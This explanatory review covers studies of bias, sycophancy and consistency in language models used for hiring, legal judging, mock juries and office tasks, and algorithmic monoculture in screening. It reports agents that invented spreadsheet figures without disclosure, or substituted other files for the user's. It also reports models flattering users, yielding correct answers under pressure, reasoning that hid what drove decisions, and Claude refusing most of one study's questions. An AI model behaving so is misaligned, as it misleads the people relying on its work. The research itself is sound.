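bias = share of group A's words that fit its stereotype + share of group B's words that fit its stereotype − 1

so 1 means that the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means no bias, and −1 means the reverse of the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 had to label 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven it labelled "girl" were humanities and five of the seven it labelled "boy" were sciences, a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When it labelled words "black" or "white", it put all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

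The study tested eight aligned models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed a bias on 19 of the 21. Larger models tended to be more biased.

The researchers also used the word pairs to test GPT-4's decisions. It overwhelmingly disagreed that women are bad at managing people, but when it had to assign Ben and Julia one workshop each, it tended to give Ben the one on management and Julia the one on weddings. It also tended to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs. When the researchers asked it to check its own answers for bias, it largely failed to find any.

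GPT-4 was less biased when it was asked about one person at a time. It answered yes for a woman studying science 91% of the time and for a woman studying humanities 100% of the time. This fits the hiring audits, where choosing between two applicants produced much larger gaps than assessing each one separately.

The word test has some value as a warning sign. A one-point rise in GPT-4's score, from neutral to fully stereotyped, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same request, so its word pairs may have influenced its decision. The decisions also closely resembled the word pairs, unlike most real office work. The format may exaggerate the scores too, because a model that treats the list as a sorting puzzle will put all the pleasant words on the same side.

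These models are now old. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on newer ones, running it 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes.

| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
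| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, the newer models were still clearly biased. Reasoning reduced Claude's score by more than two thirds. The OpenAI scores differed by a similar amount, but they came from two different models. Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemini and Llama.

Apsel and Jones then tested words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Restore" usually appears near good things and "cause" near bad ones, and models associate them accordingly. Reasoning did not weaken these associations. One explanation is that reasoning lets a model apply values from its alignment training, which cover race and gender but not the word "restore". But the models may only have learned to give acceptable answers on this kind of test, and Apsel and Jones acknowledge that the models' bias might still appear elsewhere.

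### When "black" is only a colour

Alignment training can increase bias on indirect tests. Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B with word pairs as well as direct statements. An unbiased model would link "black" with the negative word in about 50% of pairs. The unaligned version did so in 64.1%, and the aligned version in 91.4%.

The researchers think this happens because the aligned model doesn't recognise the question as one about race. "Black" and "white" can be colours or racial groups. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they found that the aligned version represented the words mainly as colours, while the unaligned version represented both meanings about equally. If the model doesn't register race, it won't apply whatever it learned about avoiding racial prejudice. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of the two words with one taken from a sentence about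 race, and the rate of biased pairs fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it is less clear that the original pairs were prejudiced. A model that reads "black" as a colour may link it with bad things because of phrases like "black mood". Sun and colleagues define bias broadly, counting any association that someone could plausibly take as racial.

The result is also weak evidence about job applications, which contain names and rarely the word "black". When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake in the same test, the aligned model linked the Black name with the negative word in 38.5% of pairs. That is below 50%, so the bias seems to have run in the opposite direction.

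### Realistic details bring the gaps back

A developer or employer can also tell a model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the task looks more like real hiring. They changed the names on real résumés for information technology jobs and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every request included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

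In the simple version, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added the name and location of a company, such as Meta, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. After this change, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black applicants for interviews more often than white applicants, by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Gender gaps also appeared, usually smaller and in favour of women.

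The effect was hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of applicants should get an interview. Removing names from résumés did not remove the bias, because models also favoured applicants who mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black university.

Meta's description contained phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", which might prompt a model to favour minorities. The researchers deleted all such phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

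A manager who read the models' explanations would not have noticed any of this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when they signaled a different race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases.

These gaps are much larger than the racial gaps in the 14-model audit, where the largest was about 3 points. The requests in that audit also named the company and its location, so those details alone may not be enough to produce a large gap. But the two studies used mostly different models. Karvonen and Marks also left out the detailed job descriptions a real employer would include, so their results don't show how large the gap will be at any particular company.

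### Did developers over-correct?

Many newer models favour Black applicants, which is surprising because models learn from text written by people, and American employers have tended to favour white applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first overcorrected, then brought models closer to neutral as developers improved it. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black ones, and the much newer GPT-5.4-mini had no measurable gap.

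Other evidence also supports this explanation. In the 14-model audit, models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women, as one would expect if the same training had caused both. In every model where Karvonen and Marks found race or gender gaps, the gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

But these audits show only when the gaps changed and can't explain why. Developers often change the training text, model size and alignment training between releases, and any of these might have reversed the gap. Newer models may have been trained on more text about hiring discrimination, including the well-known experiments from which Gao and colleagues took the names they used. Size may also matter. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B only four months apart, yet only the smaller model clearly favoured Black names.

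Over-correction is a plausible explanation for the reversed gaps, but it is not established. To test it properly, researchers still need to give the same job applications to one model before and after its alignment training, as Sun and colleagues did with their word pairs.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It makes a model inconsistent, because its answer depends on the opinion of the person asking. Suppose one manager tells an agent that an applicant looks weak, and another says the same applicant looks strong. If the agent agrees with both, the company's decisions still reflect the managers' disagreement, even though one system makes them all.

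*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on personal disputes from an online forum. Each model judged the disputes once as an independent evaluator and once in reply to the person who had described the dispute. When replying to that person, all seven switched from blaming them to excusing them significantly more often than the reverse.

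Users can also change a model's answer by challenging it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models. It also warns that the wording of the challenge can greatly affect how sycophantic a model appears.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They define

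gap = ln *p*(model's own answer) − ln *p*(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 1.5. If the model originally gave its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, the gap was 1.1, so it switches. If the probabilities were 90% and 3%, the gap was 3.4, so the suggestion moves the model just as far but doesn't change its answer.

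Researchers tested 13 versions of small open models, from before alignment training to release, and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Even before alignment training, models were swayed by a claim about the answer included with the question, and more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, the unaligned models mostly kept it. Every aligned version gave up correct answers more often than the unaligned model it came from. If the user named another answer, most aligned models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration of the evidence.

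Researchers have usually attributed sycophancy to the training stage in which models learn raters' preferences, because raters often prefer answers that agree with them. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B). The table gives the average across the three models, calculated from their results.

| Type of sycophancy | Before alignment training | After imitating examples | After learning preferences | Final model |
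|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in the last two rows came from the examples the models imitated, which developers choose, not from raters' preferences. Removing sycophancy only from the preference stage would therefore come too late.

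In the first row, the models gave up correct answers less often after alignment training, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. However, Yang and colleagues challenged the models with increasingly forceful arguments, including citations, while Yao and colleagues only objected without giving reasons. Alignment training may help a model resist bad arguments but make it more likely to give in when a user is displeased.

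In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Training models to sound friendly can have a similar effect, according to "Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy" (*Nature*, April 2026), cited in *Pander Score* (2026).

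Newer models are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested how 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, advise people who already lean towards one choice. Every model gave more considerations for that choice than against it. This is a mild form of sycophancy, since the person may be leaning towards the right choice. There was no trend towards more sycophancy over time. According to research cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

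### Which kind of fairness?

Even perfect training would need a definition of fairness, and "human values" doesn't provide one. Gao and colleagues want equal treatment, so they count a gap in favour of Black applicants as a fault, just like a gap in favour of white applicants. Karvonen and Marks try to stop race from influencing the decision at all. Sun and colleagues argue for making models more aware of race, because a model that overlooks it can't detect its own bias. Bai and colleagues also doubt that a "race-blind" model is desirable, since it couldn't detect stereotypes in its input. *AI biases as asymmetries* argues more generally that language models need uneven associations between words to work at all, so a developer can't remove every one.

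These aims can require different decisions about the same applicants. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job that requires a certificate, and 40 in the first group and 30 in the second have one. An agent that advances everyone with a certificate treats individuals alike, but the second group's selection rate is 75% of the first's, which suggests adverse impact under the 80% rule. To equalise the rates, the agent would have to reject ten qualified people from the first group or advance ten unqualified people from the second. An instruction to be fair does not specify which of these to do.

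## AI and people on the same task

Researchers have given the same legal cases to judges and to language models, which allows a more direct comparison than testing them separately. They have also compared AI with people in job interviews and office work. The models usually varied less than people, but they did not always do better work, and they shared some human biases.

### Federal judges and GPT

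In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Some judges read a sympathetic description of the defendant and others an unsympathetic one. The lower court's decision either followed earlier rulings on the same question, known as precedent, or departed from them. The description of the defendant influenced the judges' decisions, but precedent had no clear effect.

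Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o and found the opposite. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students given the same case had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

Only about eight judges decided each of the experiment's four versions of the case, so the finding about judges is fragile. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes the effect of sympathy as marginal.

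Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a case that 61 federal judges had already decided. In the case, a passenger is injured in an accident while getting a lift from a friend (Lawtee Blog, *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*). The court has to decide which state's law applies, a question lawyers call choice of law.

In some versions of the case, the court had to apply a rule, under which one fact chosen in advance, such as the place of the accident, decides which state's law applies. In others it had to apply a standard, under which the court weighs several facts, such as where the parties live and where the accident happened, and applies the law of the state with the closest connection. The versions also differed in where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were.

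GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every run, while the judges did so 52% of the time. If only two states' laws could apply, random guessing would also be right about half the time. With only 61 judges, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, but even 65% would be far below GPT-5's score. Other models ranged from 50% to 100%, so a court could not assume that another model would perform as well as GPT-5.

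### Error or judgement?

In this study, "legally correct" means the result that the rule or standard requires. Lawyers disagree about whether a judge who departs from that result has made a mistake or used good judgement.

One argument for calling the judges' departures from the law a mistake is that the question was technical. A commenter on Hacker News described the decisions as "technical rulings on matters of jurisdiction, not subjective judgments on fairness". The judges were also inconsistent, and some got the facts or the law wrong. If they had departed from the law out of a shared sense of fairness, they should have done so in the same versions of the case. They should also have departed more often under the standard, which leaves more room for judgement. They did depart more often under it, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

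Posner is less sure that following the law so strictly is a strength. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argues that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which justify decisions with formal reasoning and leave out the judges' other motives. A model may therefore imitate how judges write rather than how they decide. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the war crimes result shows either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom".

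The answer depends partly on what influenced the judges. A likeable personality is a poor reason to overturn a war crimes conviction, so in that case sympathy looks more like bias than wisdom. It might be a better reason to shorten a sentence, because courts can often consider a defendant's character at sentencing, but neither experiment asked the judges to choose a sentence.

GPT-5's perfect score also doesn't mean that it would handle every legal question as well, because it was given the facts and the governing law. Models are much less consistent when asked what an ordinary word in an insurance policy means, and often no rule settles that question. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

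### Less noise, more rigidity

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested the conflict between law and justice more widely. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with legal professionals, including judges, and members of the public. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases.

The models varied far less than people did but were much more rigid. People tended to balance the legal rule against what seemed just. The models largely ignored justice when the researchers told them to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them only somewhat less rigid.

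A court that used such a model would therefore give a lot of power to whoever wrote the model's instructions. A one-sentence instruction could move every decision from applying the law strictly to judging freely what is fair. A human judge given the same instruction would probably change less.

Katz found similar rigidity in business disputes. According to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes give up a contractual right, or share a loss, when the other side is in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as legally and morally right. A company might want this strictness in an agent that collects debts, but the company could lose a good customer whom an employee would have given more time.

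Like the audits of underwriters, these experiments measured how much different people disagreed with each other, so some of the models' advantage comes from replacing many judges with one.

### Closer to the average judge

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models can sentence more accurately than judges. In the study, 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the defendants in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average.

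The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argue that models closer to the average are also closer to any plausible correct answer. That doesn't follow. Suppose four judges give 4, 6, 8 and 14 years, and a model always gives 6. The model is 2 years from the judges' average of 8, while the judges are typically 3 years from it. But if the correct sentence is 14 years, the model is off by 8 years and the judges are off by an average of 6.

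| | Average distance from the judges' mean (8 years) | Average distance from a correct sentence of 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges | 3 years | 5 years |
| Model | 2 years | 6 years |

The model is closer to the judges' average than a typical judge is, but further from the correct sentence. Measuring distance from that average also assumes that judges as a group have no statistical bias. If they are all too harsh with a certain kind of offender, a model that copies their average would still score well. The study is therefore good evidence that the models were consistent, but much weaker evidence that they were accurate.

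### The same evidence in a different order

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects models as much as people. The researchers used data from an experiment in which 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, read summaries of six real criminal cases. Each summary had one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. Readers rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, and some also gave a rating halfway through. The researchers collected 720 ratings each from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 for comparison.

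The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last, calculated from the study's results.

| | Rating only at the end | Rating halfway and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 points | 1.77 points |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 points | 1.80 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 points | 0.60 points |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave more weight to the evidence they read last. The effect was no smaller in GPT-4o than in people, but in GPT-5.2 it was at most about a third as large as in people. Giving a rating halfway through increased the effect in every group, which matters for an agent that scores a case at each stage, such as a first screening and then a full review. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect by 0.32 points, but telling it to act as a legal expert made no reliable difference.

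The results also give a rough measure of noise. Once the order of evidence and the halfway rating are accounted for, differences between the cases explain about 93% of the remaining variation in GPT-5.2's ratings and 81% in GPT-4o's, but only about a quarter in people's. The comparison is approximate because the researchers used a more detailed statistical model for people. Two people who read the same summary often disagreed widely, while GPT-5.2 gave nearly the same rating each time, even at temperature 1.

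### Mock jurors

Models were also more consistent than people in an experiment on jury decisions, but they had some of the same biases. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) used the eight-page transcript of a fictional sexual assault trial. According to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*, 752 university students had judged the same trial in an earlier study. The trial had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race and occupation, the number of accusers, and the number of years before anyone reported the assault.

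Each of three models judged the trial 768 times.

| Juror | Average estimated probability of guilt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 58.8% | 22 to 32 points, depending on the version |
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 9.6 points |
| o1 | 66.6% | 11.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 2.7 points |

Claude's very small variation may partly reflect its temperature, which the researchers set to 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the other two.

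The models rated guilt as slightly more likely than the students did, but convicted in 21% of trials, compared with 49% for the students. Their threshold for conviction seems to have been higher. The experiment can't show which threshold was better, because the trials were invented and had no correct verdict.

Both the students and the models were harsher on white defendants. The models' odds of convicting were 58% higher when the defendant was white. The researchers' analysis suggests this was partly because the models treated white men as more typical of this crime. However, race explained only about 2% of the variation in the models' estimates of guilt.

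The models' odds of convicting were about 18 times higher with five accusers than with one. Several independent accusations can be evidence of guilt, so this is not clearly a bias, but many courts restrict such evidence because it could prejudice the jury. The models were also more likely to convict after a five-year delay in reporting than after a 35-year delay, while the delay made little difference to the students. Using a model as a juror would therefore have removed much of the noise but made the verdict depend more on the reporting delay.

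A simple audit could have missed some of this. Sun and colleagues found no racial bias in GPT-4o or o1 when they showed the models two transcripts side by side that differed only in the defendant's race. In a similar comparison of occupations, o1 judged the landscaper more likely to be guilty than the dentist. But when the models judged one trial at a time, they convicted the dentist slightly more often.

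### Prestige and sympathy for victims

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested two other influences on legal decisions. One is the virtuous victim effect, in which people think better of someone's character because that person has suffered harm. The other is the halo effect, in which one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, affects unrelated judgements.

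The models were GPT-5 Instant, GPT-5 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the test of the virtuous victim effect, they rated the character of a student whose classmate had borrowed her tablet. The classmate returned it in one version of the story and broke it in the other.

| Effect | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the student's character rating if the classmate broke the tablet, on a 9-point scale | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
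| Damages against a prestigious company, compared with an ordinary one | 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3 times as high |
| Extra prison time for a high-status defendant | 8 months | −3 to +13 months |
| Rise in the likelihood of a death sentence if the defence expert came from a less prestigious university, on a 10-point scale | 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The models' answers generally showed more sympathy for the victim than people's did, but credentials influenced them less. This evidence is weaker than that from the other courtroom experiments because the figures for people come from earlier studies that used different stories. Liu also collected only ten answers per question from each model, and Claude refused to answer most of the questions. Higher damages against a famous company may not be a bias, since courts sometimes consider a defendant's wealth when they set damages.

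The most useful result may be how much the models' awards varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and those of GPT-5 Thinking from $8 million to $35 million. Nothing in the story indicated what the harm was worth, so the models had to make up a figure. People have the same difficulty with damages, but these ranges show that models are not always consistent.

### An AI interviewer

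*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) compared AI and human interviewers using real job applicants. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Of these, 67,056 were eligible for the experiment, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications in the first two groups.

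Anna AI and the human interviewers followed the same guide and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, even when the AI had done the interview, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to offer the job.

Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. That is 12% more, or about one extra offer per hundred applicants. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. In a 2026 revision of the study, Jabarian and Henkel also report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after interviews with a person.

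The researchers attribute the results to "controlled variance", meaning that the AI conducted more structured and consistent interviews but still responded to the applicant. By their definition, though, only slightly more of the AI's interviews were comprehensive (42%, compared with 39% of the human interviewers'). About 7% of the AI's interviews had technical difficulties, and 5% of applicants ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to an AI.

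Another explanation is that recruiters judged the two kinds of interview differently. They had conducted the human-led interviews themselves but had no part in the AI's interviews, which they scored higher. If they had only been more generous to the AI's applicants, the extra hires would probably have been weaker. Instead, applicants who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. Better information is therefore a more convincing explanation, although recruiters may still have been somewhat more generous.

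In a survey, 3.30% of applicants who had spoken to the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those who had spoken to a person. This measures what applicants noticed, not how the recruiters treated them. Applicants may assume that software is impartial, and they can't see whether it asks other people different questions. The result is encouraging, but it is not evidence that men and women with the same qualifications received equal numbers of offers. The experiment also does not test products such as Eightfold's, which score applicants' answers as well.

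Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so the savings may be smaller than they appear. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. After the study, he became an unpaid adviser to PSG, which had supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

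### Office work

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents and people on complete office tasks, whereas the interviewing agent followed a guide and a person made the decision. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, such as analysing stock prices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

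On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time than people. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's.

Some failures were hard to notice. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet but could not read the scans. It invented plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports the user had supplied, so it used other reports from the web. A manager might expect a tired employee to miscopy a number, but not to invent the whole table. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this behaviour if it rewards agents for producing a result without checking how they got it.

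People also did useful things that nobody had asked for. Two of the three freelancers who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents' pages worked only on laptops.

The low prices don't include the cost of checking the AI's work. Freelancers who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, but those who handed over a whole task took 17.7% longer, mainly because they had to check and correct the result. The freelancers chose how to use AI, so those who handed over whole tasks may also have been less skilled.

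The study compares quality and speed, but each agent did each task only once, so the results can't show whether an agent would succeed or fail the same way again.

### Which tasks favour AI

AI has the clearest advantage when a task supplies the facts and a rule for deciding, as the choice-of-law case did. A model can then apply the rule to every case without sympathy or boredom changing the answer. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in office work, where agents did well on tasks that a program could carry out exactly, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, and badly on tasks that depended on vision, such as reading a scanned bill.

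A model that gives consistent overall ratings may still be consistently too strict or too generous. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared the marks that people and models gave to AI-written answers about health. The odds of giving a higher mark than people did were 0.33 for GPT-5, 0.88 for Claude and 5.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where odds of 1 would mean that the model was as strict as people. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave almost opposite advice on whether to break a contract for a better offer, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*.

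Most of these comparisons used models that are now old. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the newest model named in any of the studies, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025. The office results are probably the most outdated, because agents can now complete much longer tasks. The effect of evidence order also shrank between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Rigidity may persist longer, since GPT-5 followed the law at least as strictly as GPT-4o had. Better reasoning won't necessarily make a model more willing to depart from a rule.

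## One system in place of many people

When one model replaces many judges or recruiters, it makes consistent decisions but also repeats its mistakes. If a recruiter wrongly rejects an applicant, a recruiter at another company may judge the same file differently. But a screening system used by both companies will probably reject the applicant both times.

### Five employers, one screen

Suppose an applicant tries five employers, each of which rejects half of its applicants. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all five use the same screening system in the same way, they all make the same decision, and the chance is 50%.

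| Number of rejections | Independent decisions | Same screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | 31% | 0% |
| 3 | 31% | 0% |
| 4 | 16% | 0% |
| 5 | 3% | 50% |

With the shared screen, every employer rejects the same half of the applicants. The average number of rejections per applicant (2.5) and each employer's rejection rate are the same as without it, so an employer that looks only at its own figures would not notice the difference.

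Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm or with algorithms from the same vendor. This is already common in hiring. By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 (the largest American companies by revenue) and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

### Four million applications through one vendor

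The best evidence on what happens to applicants comes from another vendor, pymetrics. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played up to 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model (not a language model) to tell the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 received a "recommend", and the other 42% were unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

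The researchers first tested for adverse impact under the 80% rule. They counted a result as adverse impact if a group's impact ratio (its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group) was below 0.8 and the difference was too large to put down to chance.

When they pooled all the applications, every racial group passed. The algorithms recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so even the lowest ratio, 52.5 / 58.3, was 0.90. An earlier study by pymetrics also used pooled figures and found no disparity that would warrant legal scrutiny.

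Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity when an algorithm favours different groups for different jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In a hypothetical case, such a tool recommends 70% of Black and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group's applications are split equally between the two, both groups have an overall rate of 55%, but the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.67.

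American law assesses adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for each position. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions that had enough data, and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883. Those 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and the 47 received 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the algorithms had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have passed. Adverse impact by gender was much less common, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

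Only about 40% of applicants stated their race. The researchers could not test positions where fewer than 30 people did so, and they think they undercounted the problem as a result. Many of the jobs were outside the United States, so the American rule doesn't apply to them. Adverse impact can be a reason to investigate an employer, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The study did not measure how well applicants would have done the work.

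The applicants' names and résumés can't explain the gaps, because the algorithms used only data on how people played the games. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suspects that playing style acts as a proxy for race, though she calls this a guess. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, she mentions a game in which applicants pop balloons to show their tolerance for risk, and says that risk feels different to someone near the poverty line. She also notes that the models were trained on data from each client's existing employees, who probably weren't very diverse. The study has no evidence about causes.

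Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Pymetrics has been more open than other vendors, however, because it gave the researchers its data under an agreement that did not let it block publication.

### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also counted the people whom the algorithms rejected for every job they applied for. This happened to 10% of those who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. If each position had rejected 42% of its applicants independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers calculated a more exact baseline from the rejection rates of the positions people had applied for, and the real rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

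The figure for four applications is much more reliable than the one for ten. More than 35,000 people applied for exactly four positions, but only 522 applied for exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people.

In a few cases the cause was a shared model. Pymetrics had used 42 of its models for more than one employer, and an applicant to two employers with the same model got the same score from both. More often the models were different but used the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore count against an applicant at several employers during that time.

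Bommasani and colleagues checked whether ordinary hiring shows the same pattern, using the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large companies. The share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what would be expected if employers decided independently. They conclude that the excess may be specific to centralised screening.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in quality. Ten independent recruiters may all reject a weak applicant because they notice the same weakness. Some of the excess in the pymetrics data could therefore reflect sound judgement, but the researchers can't say how much without a measure of applicants' quality.

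They did find evidence that the rejected applicants could have passed elsewhere. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and all 939 applicants with usable results passed at least 52. The difficulty was finding the right employers. In a simulation where people applied more widely, but still only for jobs similar applicants had tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

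### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Employers could try to avoid a monoculture by buying from different companies. That works only if the companies' models make different mistakes.

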